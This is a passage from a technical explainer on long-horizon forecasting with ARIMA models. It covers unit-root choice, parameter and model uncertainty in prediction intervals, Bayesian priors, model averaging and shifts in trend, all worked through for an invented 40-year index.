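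Estimating the trend line from the data reduces this penalty, because a fitted line partly follows the random walk and ends closer to the last observation. With $T=40$ and $h=10$, Clements and Hendry's formulas for estimated coefficients imply that wrongly using a trend line multiplies the squared error by about 1.6, and wrongly using a random walk multiplies it by about 2.2. On squared error alone, neither mistake is clearly worse.

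A trend line fitted to 40 observations from a random walk follows the sample closely, so the deviations from it look much smaller than they really are. If a forecaster treated those deviations as white noise, the ten-year interval would contain the outcome only about half the time. Fitting a random walk to a trend-stationary series has the opposite effect and gives an interval almost three times as wide as it needs to be.

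Clements and Hendry found the same asymmetry in the standard error of the growth rate. They simulated series of 100 observations with growth of 2.5 percent a period and an error standard deviation of 5 percent. When the series was trend-stationary, the average standard error of growth from the difference-stationary model was 0.71 percentage points, but the estimates actually varied by only 0.07. When the series was difference-stationary, the average standard error from the trend line was 0.04, but the estimates varied by 0.51. The difference-stationary model therefore overstated the uncertainty by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{T}$, and the trend line understated it by roughly the same factor.

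Their last simulations made the two kinds of series harder to tell apart, and in short samples the wrong model sometimes forecast more accurately than the one that generated the data. With trend-stationary data whose deviations had a coefficient of 0.9, the random walk with drift forecast more accurately than the true model when there were fewer than 50 observations, as it has one coefficient to estimate instead of three. With difference-stationary data and a moving-average coefficient of −0.9, a plain trend line did better than the true model below 100 observations. Forty years of data is short enough for this to matter.

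In longer samples, taking an unnecessary difference usually increases forecast error more than omitting a necessary one. *Forecasting unstable processes* (2006) simulated models with three autoregressive terms, estimated them on at least 300 observations, and forecast up to 60 steps ahead. The errors below are root mean squared errors, and each percentage compares the model that imposes a unit root with the one that estimates all the coefficients freely.

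| Largest root | 10 steps ahead | 60 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% larger | 55% larger |
| 0.95 | 9% larger | 46% larger |
| 0.99 | No difference | 10% larger |
| 1 | 2% smaller | 3% smaller |

Imposing a true unit root reduces forecast error by only 2 or 3 percent, while imposing a false one can increase it by 50 percent. But those results come from samples of 300 or more, in which least squares estimates the root well. In the same study, imposing a unit root on economic data for Taiwan made long-horizon forecasts of output, prices and interest rates worse, but made exchange rate forecasts about 30 percent more accurate 20 quarters ahead.

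### Whether to test before differencing

A forecaster can always difference, never difference, or let a unit-root test decide. Diebold and Kilian (1999), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, compared the three strategies with 20,000 simulated trials per setting. They simulated series with autoregressive deviations from a trend, using parameters based on US output. The autoregressive coefficient ranged from 0.5 to 1, the sample size from 25 to 1,000 observations, and the forecast horizon from 1 to 100 steps.

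Testing first did at least as well as always differencing for almost all samples and horizons. When the coefficient is far below 1, the test detects this and the forecaster avoids the doubled error. When the coefficient is just below 1, the test usually fails to reject, and the forecaster differences the data. This often works well even though the true coefficient is not 1. Free estimates of the coefficient are biased downward, and in small samples they occasionally exceed 1, which produces absurd long-horizon forecasts. Differencing avoids both problems. With a true coefficient of 0.99, the differenced model beat the freely estimated one until the sample exceeded about 600 observations.

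Diebold and Kilian repeated the exercise for annual data with numbers based on US output per person, including an innovation standard deviation of 0.05, the same as in the invented index. Testing first was better than never differencing at all horizons when the coefficient was 0.97 or higher. With a coefficient of 0.9 it was better only up to about 70 observations, and with 0.5 the two strategies did equally well. Diebold and Kilian recommend testing first for annual series of up to 70 observations, and for longer ones if the series is likely to be very persistent. By that advice the invented index needs a test, which would almost certainly leave it with $d=1$.

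These simulations are limited evidence about ten-year intervals. They scored point forecasts, so they do not show that the chosen model's interval has the right width. They also used series with one autoregressive term and a trend that never changed.

Results from real series are similar but noisier. Franses and Kleibergen (1996), in *Unit roots in the Nelson-Plosser data*, used 14 annual US series, including real output, wages, stock prices and unemployment. Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser had found a unit root in nearly all of these series in 1982. Franses and Kleibergen fitted difference-stationary and trend-stationary models to data up to 1952, 1970 and 1976, then forecast every year to 1988, so the forecasts reached 12 to 36 years ahead. The difference-stationary model was better in 26 of the 42 comparisons and the trend-stationary model in 10, while the other 6 depended on the measure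 of error. The comparisons are far from independent, because they share 14 series and overlapping periods, and Franses and Kleibergen did not test the multi-step results for significance.

Franses and Kleibergen attribute the success of differencing in these data to trends that shifted during the forecast period. A random walk with drift starts from the series' current level, so it adapts to past shifts, whereas a fixed trend line returns the forecast to a path the series has left. If they are right, the success of differencing does not show that the series had unit roots. They did not compute intervals, but Clements and Hendry did for UK national income from 1870 to 1993. The trend-stationary intervals were generally too narrow and the difference-stationary ones too wide.

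Later work is less favourable to testing. Elliott concludes that for most single-series models, estimating the coefficients works better than imposing a unit root. Part of the disagreement with Diebold and Kilian probably comes from the trend in their simulations, which makes the downward bias worse and protection against it more valuable. *Local to unity, long-horizon forecasting thresholds for model selection in the AR(1)* (Turner, 2004) replaces the test with a threshold that depends on the horizon. The forecaster uses a random walk on one side of the threshold and the estimated model on the other.

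Another option is to average the forecasts instead of choosing one model. *Multistep Forecast Averaging with Stochastic and Deterministic Trends* (2023) weights a model that imposes a unit root and one that does not, based on how well each has forecast in the past. It cites Bruce Hansen's finding that testing first can produce large errors for some degrees of persistence, because a borderline result can switch the forecast from one model to the other. Averaging did well on monthly US data at horizons of up to twelve months. The same weights may not work for ten-year forecasts, since a 40-year series contains only four separate ten-year periods on which to base them.

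### Why the standard formulas fail near a unit root

The error in an estimated coefficient is not negligible in a ten-year forecast from 40 years of data, because the horizon is a quarter as long as the sample. The usual justification for using the estimate in the interval formula is that it approaches the true value as the sample grows, but this assumes a fixed horizon.

To see why, write the coefficient as $\phi = 1-k/T$, so that $k=0$ is a unit root and, with 40 observations, $k=4$ is a coefficient of 0.9. The psi weight at horizon $h$ is then

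$$\psi_h = \left(1-\frac{k}{T}\right)^h \approx e^{-kh/T}.$$

When $h$ is a quarter of $T$, the weight is 1 if $k=0$, about 0.37 if $k=4$ and about 0.08 if $k=10$. Near a unit root, the error in the estimate of $\phi$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, so the error in $k$ does not shrink. A forecast 1,000 steps ahead from 4,000 observations would be just as uncertain as a forecast 10 steps ahead from 40.

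The estimate is also biased downward, which makes the interval too narrow. When the regression includes a trend and the true coefficient is 1, the least-squares estimate is too low by about $10/T$ on average, so with 40 observations it is typically about 0.75. A forecaster who put 0.75 and $\sigma=0.05$ into the formula would get a ten-year half-width of 0.15, less than half the correct 0.31.

Phillips (1995), in *Impulse Response and Forecast Error Variance Asymptotics in Nonstationary VAR's*, proved a general version of this result for vector autoregressions, which forecast several series from one another's past values. When the model has roots at or near one, the estimated psi weights at long horizons remain random however large the sample, instead of approaching the true ones, and the estimated forecast variance tends to be too small.

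The shape of the error distribution changes too. *The Behavior of Forecast Errors from a Nearly Integrated AR(1) Model* (1999) let the sample and the horizon grow together and found that the forecast error has two independent parts. The part from future innovations is normal, but the part from the estimated coefficient is not, so 1.96 is no longer the right multiplier for 95% coverage. The usual corrections for estimation error do not solve this, because they treat $\hat\phi^h$ as if it were roughly linear in $\hat\phi$. *Local Projections or VARs?* (2025) identifies this approximation as the reason conventional intervals for long-run effects become unreliable, even when the model is correct.

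Stock (1996), in *VAR, Error Correction and Pretest Forecasts at Long Horizons*, considered forecasts four years ahead from 20 to 40 years of data, and argued that even efficient tests may not remove the problem and may leave the forecaster with large errors and undesirably wide intervals. Forecasting ten years ahead from 40 years of data is harder than any of these cases. Imposing $d=1$ removes the estimated coefficient, so every weight in the random walk is exactly 1 and the formula works again, apart from the extra variance from estimating the drift. The interval is then correct only if the unit root is real, which 40 observations cannot establish.

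### Fractional differencing

The order of differencing can be a fraction. Clive Granger, Roselyne Joyeux and Jonathan Hosking introduced fractional differencing in the early 1980s for series in which the effects of shocks fade much more slowly than in an ordinary autoregression. In the simplest such model, the psi weights start at 1, and the weight at lag $j$ is the previous weight multiplied by $(j-1+d)/j$. With $d=0.7$, the first four weights are 1, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.54, and the weight at lag 9 is still 0.39, compared with 0.04 for a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.7.

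Fractional orders of differencing give growth rates between those of the integer orders. The interval's width levels off if $d$ is below 0.5 and grows like $h^{d-0.5}$ if $d$ is above 0.5, which gives $\sqrt{h}$ at $d=1$ and $h^{1.5}$ at $d=2$. With $\sigma=0.05$ and $d=0.7$, the ten-year half-width is 0.18, compared with 0.31 for the random walk ($d=1$).

Slow fading is one of several patterns that fall between a trend line and a random walk. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (2020) describes a method by Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson that allows for three of them at once: fractional differencing, a coefficient slightly below 1, and a local-level model, in which the mean of the series wanders slowly. The data are seldom enough to tell these patterns apart. *Persistence-Robust Surplus-Lag Granger Causality Testing* quotes a remark by Phillips that "no one really understands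 trends" and notes that a series with a few sudden breaks can also look like one with long memory.

Estimating $d$ as a continuous quantity at least shows how imprecisely 40 observations determine it. In the simplest fractional model the estimate has a standard error of about 0.12, so an estimate of 0.7 is consistent with true values from about 0.45 to 0.95. Over that range the ten-year half-width runs from 0.12 to 0.28.

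## Adding the uncertainty in the estimated parameters

Even with the right order of differencing, the forecaster has to estimate the drift and other coefficients from limited data. The standard interval treats those estimates as exact and counts only the uncertainty from future innovations. It also ignores uncertainty about the choice of model and about whether the past pattern will continue. In a 2014 R-bloggers post, *Prediction intervals too narrow*, Rob Hyndman reports that because of such omissions, nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models, a closely related family, may cover the actual value only 71 to 87 percent of the time.

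Parameter uncertainty is the easiest of the three missing sources to deal with, because the model's assumptions determine its size. There is an exact formula for a random walk with drift, but most other models need an approximation or a simulation.

### The extra variance from an estimated drift

In a random walk with drift $c$, the forecaster estimates the drift as the average of $n$ past changes. Each change is $c$ plus an innovation, so the estimate is the true drift plus the average of $n$ past innovations:

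$$\hat{c} = c + \frac{1}{n}\left(\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_n\right).$$

The forecast for $h$ steps ahead adds $\hat{c}$ to the last observation $h$ times, so any error in the drift also counts $h$ times. The forecast error is

$$\left(\varepsilon_{n+1}+\dots+\varepsilon_{n+h}\right) - h\,(\hat{c}-c).$$

The sum of future innovations has variance $h\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ past innovations has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and multiplying it by $h$ multiplies its variance by $h^2$. Past and future innovations are unrelated, so the two variances add up to

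$$\sigma^2\left(h+\frac{h^2}{n}\right) = h\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{h}{n}\right).$$

Estimating the drift therefore widens the interval by a factor of $\sqrt{1+h/n}$. For the invented index, with $n=40$ and $h=10$, the factor is 1.12. The half-width rises from 0.31 to 0.35, and the interval for year ten becomes 95 to 191 instead of 99 to 184. The chance that the index is below 100 in year ten rises from about 3 percent to between 4 and 5 percent.

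The correction is much larger when the history is short. In the table, the drift is always 0.03 and $\sigma$ is always 0.05, and only the number of past changes varies. The last column gives the actual coverage of the standard 95% interval, which omits the correction.

| Past yearly changes | Widening factor | Corrected interval for year ten | Coverage of the standard interval |
|---|---|---|---|
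| 10 | 1.41 | 87 to 209 | 83% |
| 20 | 1.22 | 92 to 197 | 89% |
| 40 | 1.12 | 95 to 191 | 92% |
| 80 | 1.06 | 97 to 188 | 94% |

A forecaster who trusts only the last ten years of growth needs an interval 41 percent wider than the standard one. Monthly data would not help either, because $h/n$ would still be a quarter.

The forecaster also has to estimate $\sigma$. If the innovations are normally distributed, replacing 1.96 with the corresponding value from Student's t distribution makes the coverage exactly 95%. That value is 2.02 with 40 changes, which gives an interval of 94 to 193, and 2.26 with ten changes, which gives an interval of 81 to 224.

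Other models with $d=1$ need about the same widening at long horizons. For the ARIMA(1,1,0) model with $\phi=0.5$, the ten-year half-width rises from 0.57 to about 0.63, or 11 percent. Clements and Hendry explain that the drift matters most because error in its estimate adds an amount to the forecast variance that grows with the square of the horizon, whereas errors in the other coefficients add an amount that shrinks like $1/T$ and does not depend on the horizon.

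### What R's functions include

Hyndman's post uses two functions in the R package forecast, Arima and rwf, to fit the same random walk with drift. The prediction intervals from Arima leave out the uncertainty in the estimated drift, while those from rwf include it. His example simulates 50 observations and forecasts 40 steps ahead. By the formula, the rwf interval is about 35 percent wider at step 40.

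The difference still exists in 2026. The manual page *rw_model* (2026), which describes the function that rwf now uses, notes that the function's standard errors allow for an estimated drift, unlike those from an ARIMA model fitted directly. The release notes for forecast (2026) list no change to Arima on this point. The newer package, fable, has the same difference between its random-walk and ARIMA functions.

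R's built-in forecasting function for ARIMA models also leaves the term out. R Documentation's *Forecast from ARIMA fits* states that the standard errors exclude uncertainty in the ARMA and regression coefficients, which include the drift, and cites a textbook by Andrew Harvey for the view that the effect is small. That is reasonable for one-year forecasts, where estimating the drift widens the invented index's interval by only about 1 percent, but less so at ten years, where it widens the interval by 12 percent. Users of these functions can make the correction by hand by multiplying the half-width in logarithms by $\sqrt{1+h/n}$.

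### Growth with the square of the horizon

The $h^2/n$ term grows faster than the $h$ term, and the two are equal when the horizon is as long as the history. Beyond that, the width grows almost in proportion to $h$ instead of $\sqrt{h}$. For the invented index, the half-width is 0.54 at 20 years and 0.88 at 40 years, compared with 0.44 and 0.62 if the drift were known.

Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that the forecast variance eventually grows with $h^2$ in trend-stationary models too. This weakened a popular argument for unit roots. With known coefficients, the interval around a trend line stops widening, so a forecaster would be as confident about national income in 2200 as in 2000. That seems absurd, and some economists therefore preferred models with a unit root. Sampson replied that the absurdity comes from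 assuming that the trend line is known.

The formula for a fitted trend line, however, gives a very different size of effect at ten years. If the deviations from the line are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, Clements and Hendry's approximation for the forecast variance is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{4}{T}+\frac{12h}{T^2}+\frac{12h^2}{T^3}\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of observations. The coefficient on $h^2$ is $12/T^3$, compared with $1/T$ for the random walk with drift. With 40 observations it is 133 times smaller.

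The slope is estimated less precisely for a random walk than for a trend line because the average change in a random walk depends only on the first and last observations, and the last one carries the accumulated effect of all the innovations. A deviation from a trend line affects only one year, so all 40 observations give information about the slope, especially those near the two ends of the sample, which are far apart. With $\sigma=0.05$ in both models, the standard error of the slope is 0.0007 for the trend line and 0.008 for the random walk.

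If $\sigma$ stays at 0.05, the invented index's ten-year interval has a half-width of about 0.11 around a fitted trend line, compared with 0.098 around a known one. If $\sigma$ is instead 0.035, as independent departures from a trend would imply, estimating the line widens the interval only from 126–145 to 125–146. The $h^2$ term does not exceed the variance of a single deviation until about 73 years ahead. Sampson's result is therefore correct but helps little in choosing between the models at ten years, where the random walk's interval is still more than three times as wide.

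Clements and Hendry add that the two variances grow at the same rate only if the sample size stays fixed while the horizon increases. If the sample grows too, even slowly, the variance of the difference-stationary model eventually becomes far larger than the other. A single forecast made today uses a fixed sample, so Sampson's condition holds.

### Why least squares understates persistence

Least squares tends to underestimate the autoregressive coefficient, and unit-root tests have to allow for this bias. It arises because least squares chooses the coefficient and the mean of the series together to fit the past as closely as possible. A persistent series can stay above its true mean for decades. In a short sample, the estimated mean is then too high, and the series seems to cross its mean more often and return to it faster than it really does. Fitting a trend line makes the bias worse, because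 a line can follow a slow drift more closely than a constant can.

A standard approximation is that the estimated coefficient is too low by $(1+3\phi)/T$ on average when the forecaster estimates the mean. For a true coefficient of 0.9 and 40 observations, this is about 0.09, so a typical estimate is 0.81. With $\sigma=0.05$, the prediction interval formula then gives a ten-year half-width of 0.17 instead of the correct 0.21. The point forecast also moves back towards the estimated mean too quickly.

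Even with an unbiased estimate, underestimating the coefficient distorts the interval's width more than overestimating it by the same amount. The ten-year half-width is 0.14 for a coefficient of 0.7, 0.16 for 0.8, 0.21 for 0.9 and 0.31 for 1. If the estimate is 0.8, the half-width is about 0.02 too large when the true coefficient is 0.7 and about 0.05 too small when it is 0.9.

Models with $d=1$ have a milder version of the same problem. If the yearly changes have a true autoregressive coefficient of 0.5, the typical estimate from 40 changes is about 0.44. Shocks then appear to have a smaller long-run effect than they do, and the ten-year interval is about 9 percent too narrow.

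*Prediction Intervals with ARIMA Processes* (Smith and Jarvis, 2015) describes how parameter uncertainty affects insurers and pension funds. When past data have moved within a narrow range, a fitted model may return quickly to the middle of that range, but a model that moves slowly towards a value far outside it could fit the data nearly as well. An interval that allows for both possibilities can be far wider than the usual one, so the usual one may understate the risk of some investment strategies. Short, calm histories are especially dangerous because a ten-year interval based on them will look precise despite this uncertainty.

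### Approximations and simulations

A plug-in interval treats the estimated coefficients as if they were true. The drift formula corrects it exactly, but autoregressive and moving-average coefficients have no equally simple formula because the forecast depends on their powers and products.

One solution is to approximate the added variance, using the fact that small errors in the coefficients change the forecast roughly in proportion. The forecaster works out how sensitive the forecast is to each coefficient, combines these sensitivities with the coefficients' estimated variances and covariances, and adds the result to the usual forecast variance. For the drift, the sensitivity is exactly $h$, which gives the $h^2/n$ term.

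Another solution is Bayesian simulation. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different coefficient values are before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution. The computer draws a set of coefficients from the posterior, simulates future values from them, and repeats both steps many times. The spread of the simulated futures reflects both the innovations and the uncertainty about the coefficients.

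Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, tested both solutions on series simulated from the additive Holt–Winters model, a seasonal forecasting method equivalent to a seasonal ARIMA model. They measured coverage as a percentage of nominal coverage, averaged over 90%, 95% and 99% intervals, so the target is 100. A score of 78 would mean that a 95% interval contained the outcome about 74% of the time.

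| Setting | Plug-in | Linear approximation | Bayesian simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly data, 1 step ahead | 88 | 95 | 97 |
| Quarterly data, 8 steps ahead | 78 | 86 | 88 |
| Quarterly data, 16 observations | 68 | 84 | 89 |
| Quarterly data, 72 observations | 92 | 95 | 95 |
| Monthly data, 36 observations | 76 | 83 | 96 |

The plug-in interval did worse at longer horizons and in shorter samples. Bayesian simulation did best or tied for best in every row, though the linear approximation matched it with 72 observations. The longest horizon was two years. Each combination of settings had only ten simulated series, so small differences between the methods mean little. Even the best method fell well short of 100 for quarterly forecasts eight steps ahead.

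A forecaster who does not want to choose a prior or assume normal innovations can use a bootstrap that re-estimates the model. The residual bootstrap described earlier keeps the coefficients fixed and randomises only the future innovations. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2004), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, also randomise the past:

1. Fit the model, then centre the residuals on zero and rescale them slightly.
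2. Use randomly chosen residuals to generate an artificial history from the fitted model, and estimate the coefficients again from that history.
3. Forecast from the real last observations, using the new coefficients and randomly chosen residuals as future innovations.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times (they used 1,000).
5. Take the interval's ends from the percentiles of the simulated future values.

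One test of the bootstrap used a persistent model with two autoregressive terms and normal innovations, forecasting three steps ahead with a nominal coverage of 80%. With 25 observations, the standard interval covered 70.0% of outcomes and the bootstrap interval covered 73.3%. Coverage was 75.7% and 76.9% with 50 observations, and 78.0% and 78.3% with 100. In the smallest sample, the bootstrap closed only about a third of the gap to 80%, probably in part because each artificial history is generated from coefficients that are already too low on average, and estimating them again lowers them further.

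For a model with $d=2$, their standard 95% interval covered 98 to 99 percent of outcomes three steps ahead, which looks like a contradiction but probably results from how they computed the standard intervals. With 100 observations, those intervals had an average length of 27.7, whereas the variance formula with the true coefficients gives 19.7, and estimation error is too small in a sample of that size to explain the difference. In *Effects of parameter estimation on prediction densities* (2001), the same three researchers found that allowing for parameter uncertainty also brought average coverage closer to nominal in seasonal ARIMA models.

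### A test with 40 years of data and a ten-year horizon

Helske and Nyblom (2015), in *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation*, used the same sample size and horizon as the invented index. They fitted first-order autoregressions to annual growth in the gross domestic product of the United Kingdom and Spain from 1962 to 2001, then forecast each year to 2011.

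Their method draws a value of $\sigma$, then draws coefficients from a normal distribution centred on the least-squares estimates. For each draw, it uses the psi weights to calculate the forecast's mean and variance, and from these the probability that growth will be below any given value. It averages those probabilities over all the draws and finds the two values between which growth falls with the stated probability. This gives a less noisy answer than simulating a random future path for each draw, for the same amount of computing.

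For Spain, where the estimated coefficient was 0.65, a nominal 90 percent plug-in interval ten years ahead would have a coverage of 85.0 percent if the fitted model were true, and a simulated interval 89.2 percent. For the United Kingdom, with a coefficient of 0.35, the figures were 88.1 and 90.6 percent. The plug-in interval for Spanish growth in 2011 ran from −0.4 to 7.5 percent, and the simulated interval was about 15 percent wider, from −1.1 to 8.0 percent.

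These intervals are for growth in a single year. An interval for the level of output in 2011 would need a larger correction, because an error in estimated average growth adds up over the ten years, as an error in the drift does.

In separate simulations with 30 observations, Helske and Nyblom found that the plug-in interval did worst for persistent series at long horizons. With 100 observations and a coefficient of 0.5, it had roughly the right coverage even ten steps ahead. Their method lost at most about one percentage point of coverage when the innovations had heavier tails than a normal distribution. They suggest using it by default, since it is fast and hardly ever does worse than the plug-in method.

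The simulation corrects only for uncertainty about the coefficients. In 2009, after the financial crisis, growth in both countries fell below the lower ends of both the plug-in and the simulated 90% intervals. A 90% interval should miss about one year in ten, but Helske and Nyblom calculated that drops this large had a probability of less than 1 percent under their models.

### How the prior affects long horizons

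For a random walk with drift, a flat prior, which treats all values of the drift as equally plausible, gives the same interval as the drift formula with the Student's t multiplier. A forecaster with outside evidence can use a narrower prior. Suppose similar indices suggest a drift of about 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Combining this with the estimate of 0.03 and its standard error of 0.008 gives a drift of 0.026. The median for year ten falls from 135 to 130, and the interval becomes 93 to 181 instead of 95 to 191.

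Priors on autoregressive coefficients are harder to judge, because priors that give nearly identical estimates can give very different long-run forecasts. Koop, Osiewalski and Steel (1992), in *Bayesian Long-Run Prediction in Time Series Models*, showed this with the logarithm of US nominal wages from 1900 to 1988. They modelled it as a trend with autoregressive deviations and compared flat priors on the autoregressive coefficient, which differed only in their upper limit. The posterior mean of the coefficient was 0.953 with a limit of 1, and 0.959 with a higher limit or none. The table gives the standard deviation of the log wage forecast.

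| Years ahead | Coefficient up to 1 | Up to 1.05 | Up to 1.1 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.211 | 0.222 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 25 | 0.366 | 0.431 | 0.442 | 0.443 |
| 50 | 0.619 | 0.978 | 1.143 | Infinite |

The differences come from coefficients slightly above 1, which make the effects of shocks grow over time. With a coefficient of 1.05, a shock is 1.6 times its original size after ten years and 11 times after fifty. Such values are improbable given the data, but their effect on the forecast variance grows so fast that they eventually account for most of it. If the coefficient has no upper limit, the variance becomes infinite beyond 42 years. Koop and colleagues showed that the variance is infinite even one year ahead under a prior that Phillips proposed in 1991 as an objective choice. Even if the coefficient is restricted to values below 1, the variance does not level off, since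 values very close to 1 remain possible.

In the wage series, which has 89 observations, the priors differ by only about 6 percent at ten years. As a fraction of the sample, a ten-year forecast from a 40-year history is comparable to a 22-year forecast from the wage data, where the same priors would differ by roughly 15 to 20 percent. Helske and Nyblom's Spanish forecast shows how large the effect can be at this sample size. Replacing the flat prior with Jeffreys's prior, a standard choice that gives more weight to coefficients near 1, raised the upper end of the interval for 2011 from 8.0 to 9.8 percent, even though the two priors had almost the same average coverage, 89.2 and 89.5 percent.

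Koop and colleagues also point out that if a forecaster imposes a unit root by setting the coefficient to 1, the time trend needs to be dropped from the regression, because leaving it in implies a quadratic trend in the level. For US wages 50 years ahead, leaving it in gave a forecast about 3.5 times as high as that of a random walk with drift, and a standard deviation of 1.06 instead of 0.56. If the coefficient is estimated, running the simulation with two or three reasonable priors takes little effort and shows how much of a ten-year interval's width comes from the prior.

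## Allowing for a wrong model or a change in the trend

The corrected interval for the invented index, 95 to 191, assumes that the index has followed a random walk with a single drift for 40 years and will do so for ten more. It still omits two of the sources of error that make intervals too narrow. The forecaster may have picked the wrong model, or the index may stop following the right one. No single fitted model can measure either risk, because its formulas assume that the model is correct and will remain so.

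### Choosing a model and then treating it as known

Forecasters search through many ARIMA models because they do not know which one is right, but then compute the interval as if they had known from the start, which Chatfield finds illogical. The search also makes the chosen model's fit look better than it is. Suppose a forecaster tries ten extra terms that have no real effect, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking significant. If the tests are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of these terms enters the model. It then fits some of the noise, so the estimate of $\sigma$ is too small and the interval too narrow.

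Chatfield and Faraway fitted several neural networks to a well-known series of airline data. The standard deviation of the networks' one-step forecast errors was about twice as large on new data as on the data used for fitting. The gap was wider for the more complicated networks, which had fitted the original data better.

Chatfield also describes a ten-year case in which David Draper compared the 1990 intervals from ten econometric models that forecast the price of oil from data up to 1980. The intervals often differed greatly, and none contained the actual price. Draper estimated that uncertainty about the future within the chosen model made up only about 20 percent of the total forecast variance. An interval based on only that 20 percent is less than half as wide as it should be, since $\sqrt{0.2}$ is about 0.45.

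Draper's 20 percent is for one volatile price and one set of models, so it doesn't show how large the problem is elsewhere. But model choice can matter more than parameter uncertainty in ARIMA forecasts too. In another of Chatfield's examples, an ARIMA(1,1,0) model and a stationary model with two autoregressive terms both fitted a series plausibly, but their intervals differed in width by much more than parameter uncertainty could explain. The wider interval was more realistic because the series had risen sharply, and perhaps unforeseeably, near its end.

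### Coverage when software selects the orders

Peter Ellis measured how much the search worsens forecasts in the Free Range Stats post that lists the five sources of forecast error. He generated 10,000 series of 100 observations from an ARIMA(1,1,1) model with both coefficients equal to 0.5. For each series, he fitted two models to the first 90 observations, one with the true orders and one with orders chosen by R's automatic search, and used them to forecast the last ten.

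With the true orders, the 80% and 95% intervals contained slightly fewer outcomes than they should. Coverage was noticeably lower with selected orders, and it fell further as the horizon grew. Ellis suspects the main cause is the order of differencing, which would fit because its effect on interval width also grows with the horizon.

Model selection lowers coverage even if it makes intervals too wide as often as too narrow. A nominal 95% interval that is half as wide as it should be contains 67% of outcomes, while one twice as wide contains nearly 100%. If both mistakes were equally common, average coverage would be about 84%.

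Ellis expects worse results on real data, because his simulated series had no outliers or changes in behaviour, and the true model was always among the candidates. In his test on freerangestats.info with the 3,003 series of the M3 forecasting competition, the 95% intervals from R's automatic ARIMA search contained 88% of outcomes. Resampling the residuals instead of using the formula gave 86%, so it did not help when the model itself was wrong.

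In that test, coverage was better for series with longer forecast horizons, the opposite of the simulation result. The two results may not conflict, because the longest forecasts in the M3 data are for monthly series and the shortest are for annual ones, so the comparison mixes the effect of the horizon with that of the kind of data. None of the forecasts went beyond 18 steps.

### Combining models through their simulated paths

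A forecaster who cannot tell which of several models is right can use all of them. With simulated paths this takes little extra work:

1. Fit each plausible model and give it a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Pick a model at random, with probability equal to its weight.
3. Draw its coefficients, allowing for their uncertainty, and simulate one path to year ten.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times and take the interval's ends from the percentiles of all the year-ten values together.

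The result is a mixture of the models' forecast distributions. If model $i$ has weight $w_i$, mean $m_i$ and variance $v_i$, and $\bar m$ is the weighted average of the means, the variance of the mixture is

$$\sum_i w_i v_i + \sum_i w_i (m_i-\bar m)^2.$$

The first sum is the average variance within the models. The second is zero if all the models have the same mean, and it grows with the square of the distance between the means.

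For the invented index, suppose that the last ten yearly changes averaged 0.01 and the 30 before them averaged 0.037, which is consistent with the overall average of 0.03. One model keeps a single drift of 0.03. The other has a drift that fell to 0.01 ten years ago, an estimate based on only ten changes. The difference between the two periods is about 1.5 standard errors, which is too small to establish whether the drift changed. The table compares ways of combining the two models with equal weights.

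| Forecast for year ten | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Single drift of 0.03 | 95 to 191 |
| Drift of 0.01 since ten years ago | 71 to 171 |
| Average of the two intervals' ends (in logarithms) | 82 to 181 |
| Mixture of simulated paths | 76 to 184 |
| Lowest lower end to highest upper end | 71 to 191 |

The difference between the two forecasts accounts for about a fifth of the mixture's variance. Averaging the ends of the intervals leaves this part out. Pairing one path from each model and taking the midpoint is a worse mistake, because independent errors partly cancel. The resulting interval, 92 to 162, is narrower than either model's own.

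Ellis used the last method in the table to combine the automatic ARIMA model with an exponential smoothing model. On the M3 data, the combined 95% intervals contained 94% of outcomes, and the 80% intervals contained 83%. The method is simple, but no theory justifies the probability attached to its intervals, and adding another model can only widen them, however implausible that model is.

Reasonable weights solve that problem. A common choice makes each weight proportional to $e^{-\text{BIC}/2}$, where the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) falls as the fit improves and rises by the logarithm of the number of observations for each coefficient. For the invented index, this gives the model with a single drift a weight of about 0.69 and the model with a changed drift 0.31, and the mixture's prediction interval runs from 80 to 187. If the forecaster picked the date of the change by looking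 for the biggest drop, 0.31 is too high.

These weights depend on how well each model predicted one year at a time. Two models can be nearly equal on that measure and still have very different ten-year intervals, so a forecaster should also report each model's interval. A mixture cannot cover possibilities that all its models leave out. Mixing Draper's ten oil models would have widened the interval, but the actual price was outside all ten models' intervals.

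### Shifts in the mean or the trend

The second risk is that the series itself changes. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, describe an older theory that assumed a good model and a stable economy. If both assumptions held, the best-fitting model would forecast best, its intervals would be a good guide to future errors, and combining models would bring no benefit. The record of economic forecasting contradicts all three conclusions, so Hendry and Clements assume instead that every model is wrong in many ways and that economies sometimes shift suddenly.

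They list nine sources of forecast error, including wrong coefficients, inaccurate data and the build-up of ordinary innovations. They define forecast failure as forecasts doing significantly worse than a model's past performance implied. Their theory, simulations and evidence from real forecasts all point to shifts in the mean or trend as its main cause. Such a shift pushes every later forecast error in the same direction. By contrast, even large changes in the coefficients of variables that average zero have little effect on forecast errors.

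In a random walk with drift, a change in the drift is the harmful shift because the error it causes grows by the same amount each year. Suppose the invented index's drift falls from 0.03 to 0.01 just after the forecast. Next year's 95% interval still has 93% coverage, so the change would be hard to notice. By year ten the forecast is 0.20 too high on the log scale, and the standard interval of 99 to 184 has only 76% coverage.

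Differencing protects against some shifts that have already happened, because the forecast starts from the series' current level. Differencing twice also protects against past changes in the drift, but it gives the ARIMA(0,2,0) model an extremely wide ten-year interval.

Short and long horizons therefore need different remedies. Hendry and Clements cite a study of the Norwegian central bank's forecasting model, in which simple methods beat the bank's model up to four quarters ahead even though they fitted past data poorly. At 12 quarters, still far short of ten years, the bank's model was more accurate because the simple methods' larger variance outweighed their smaller bias.

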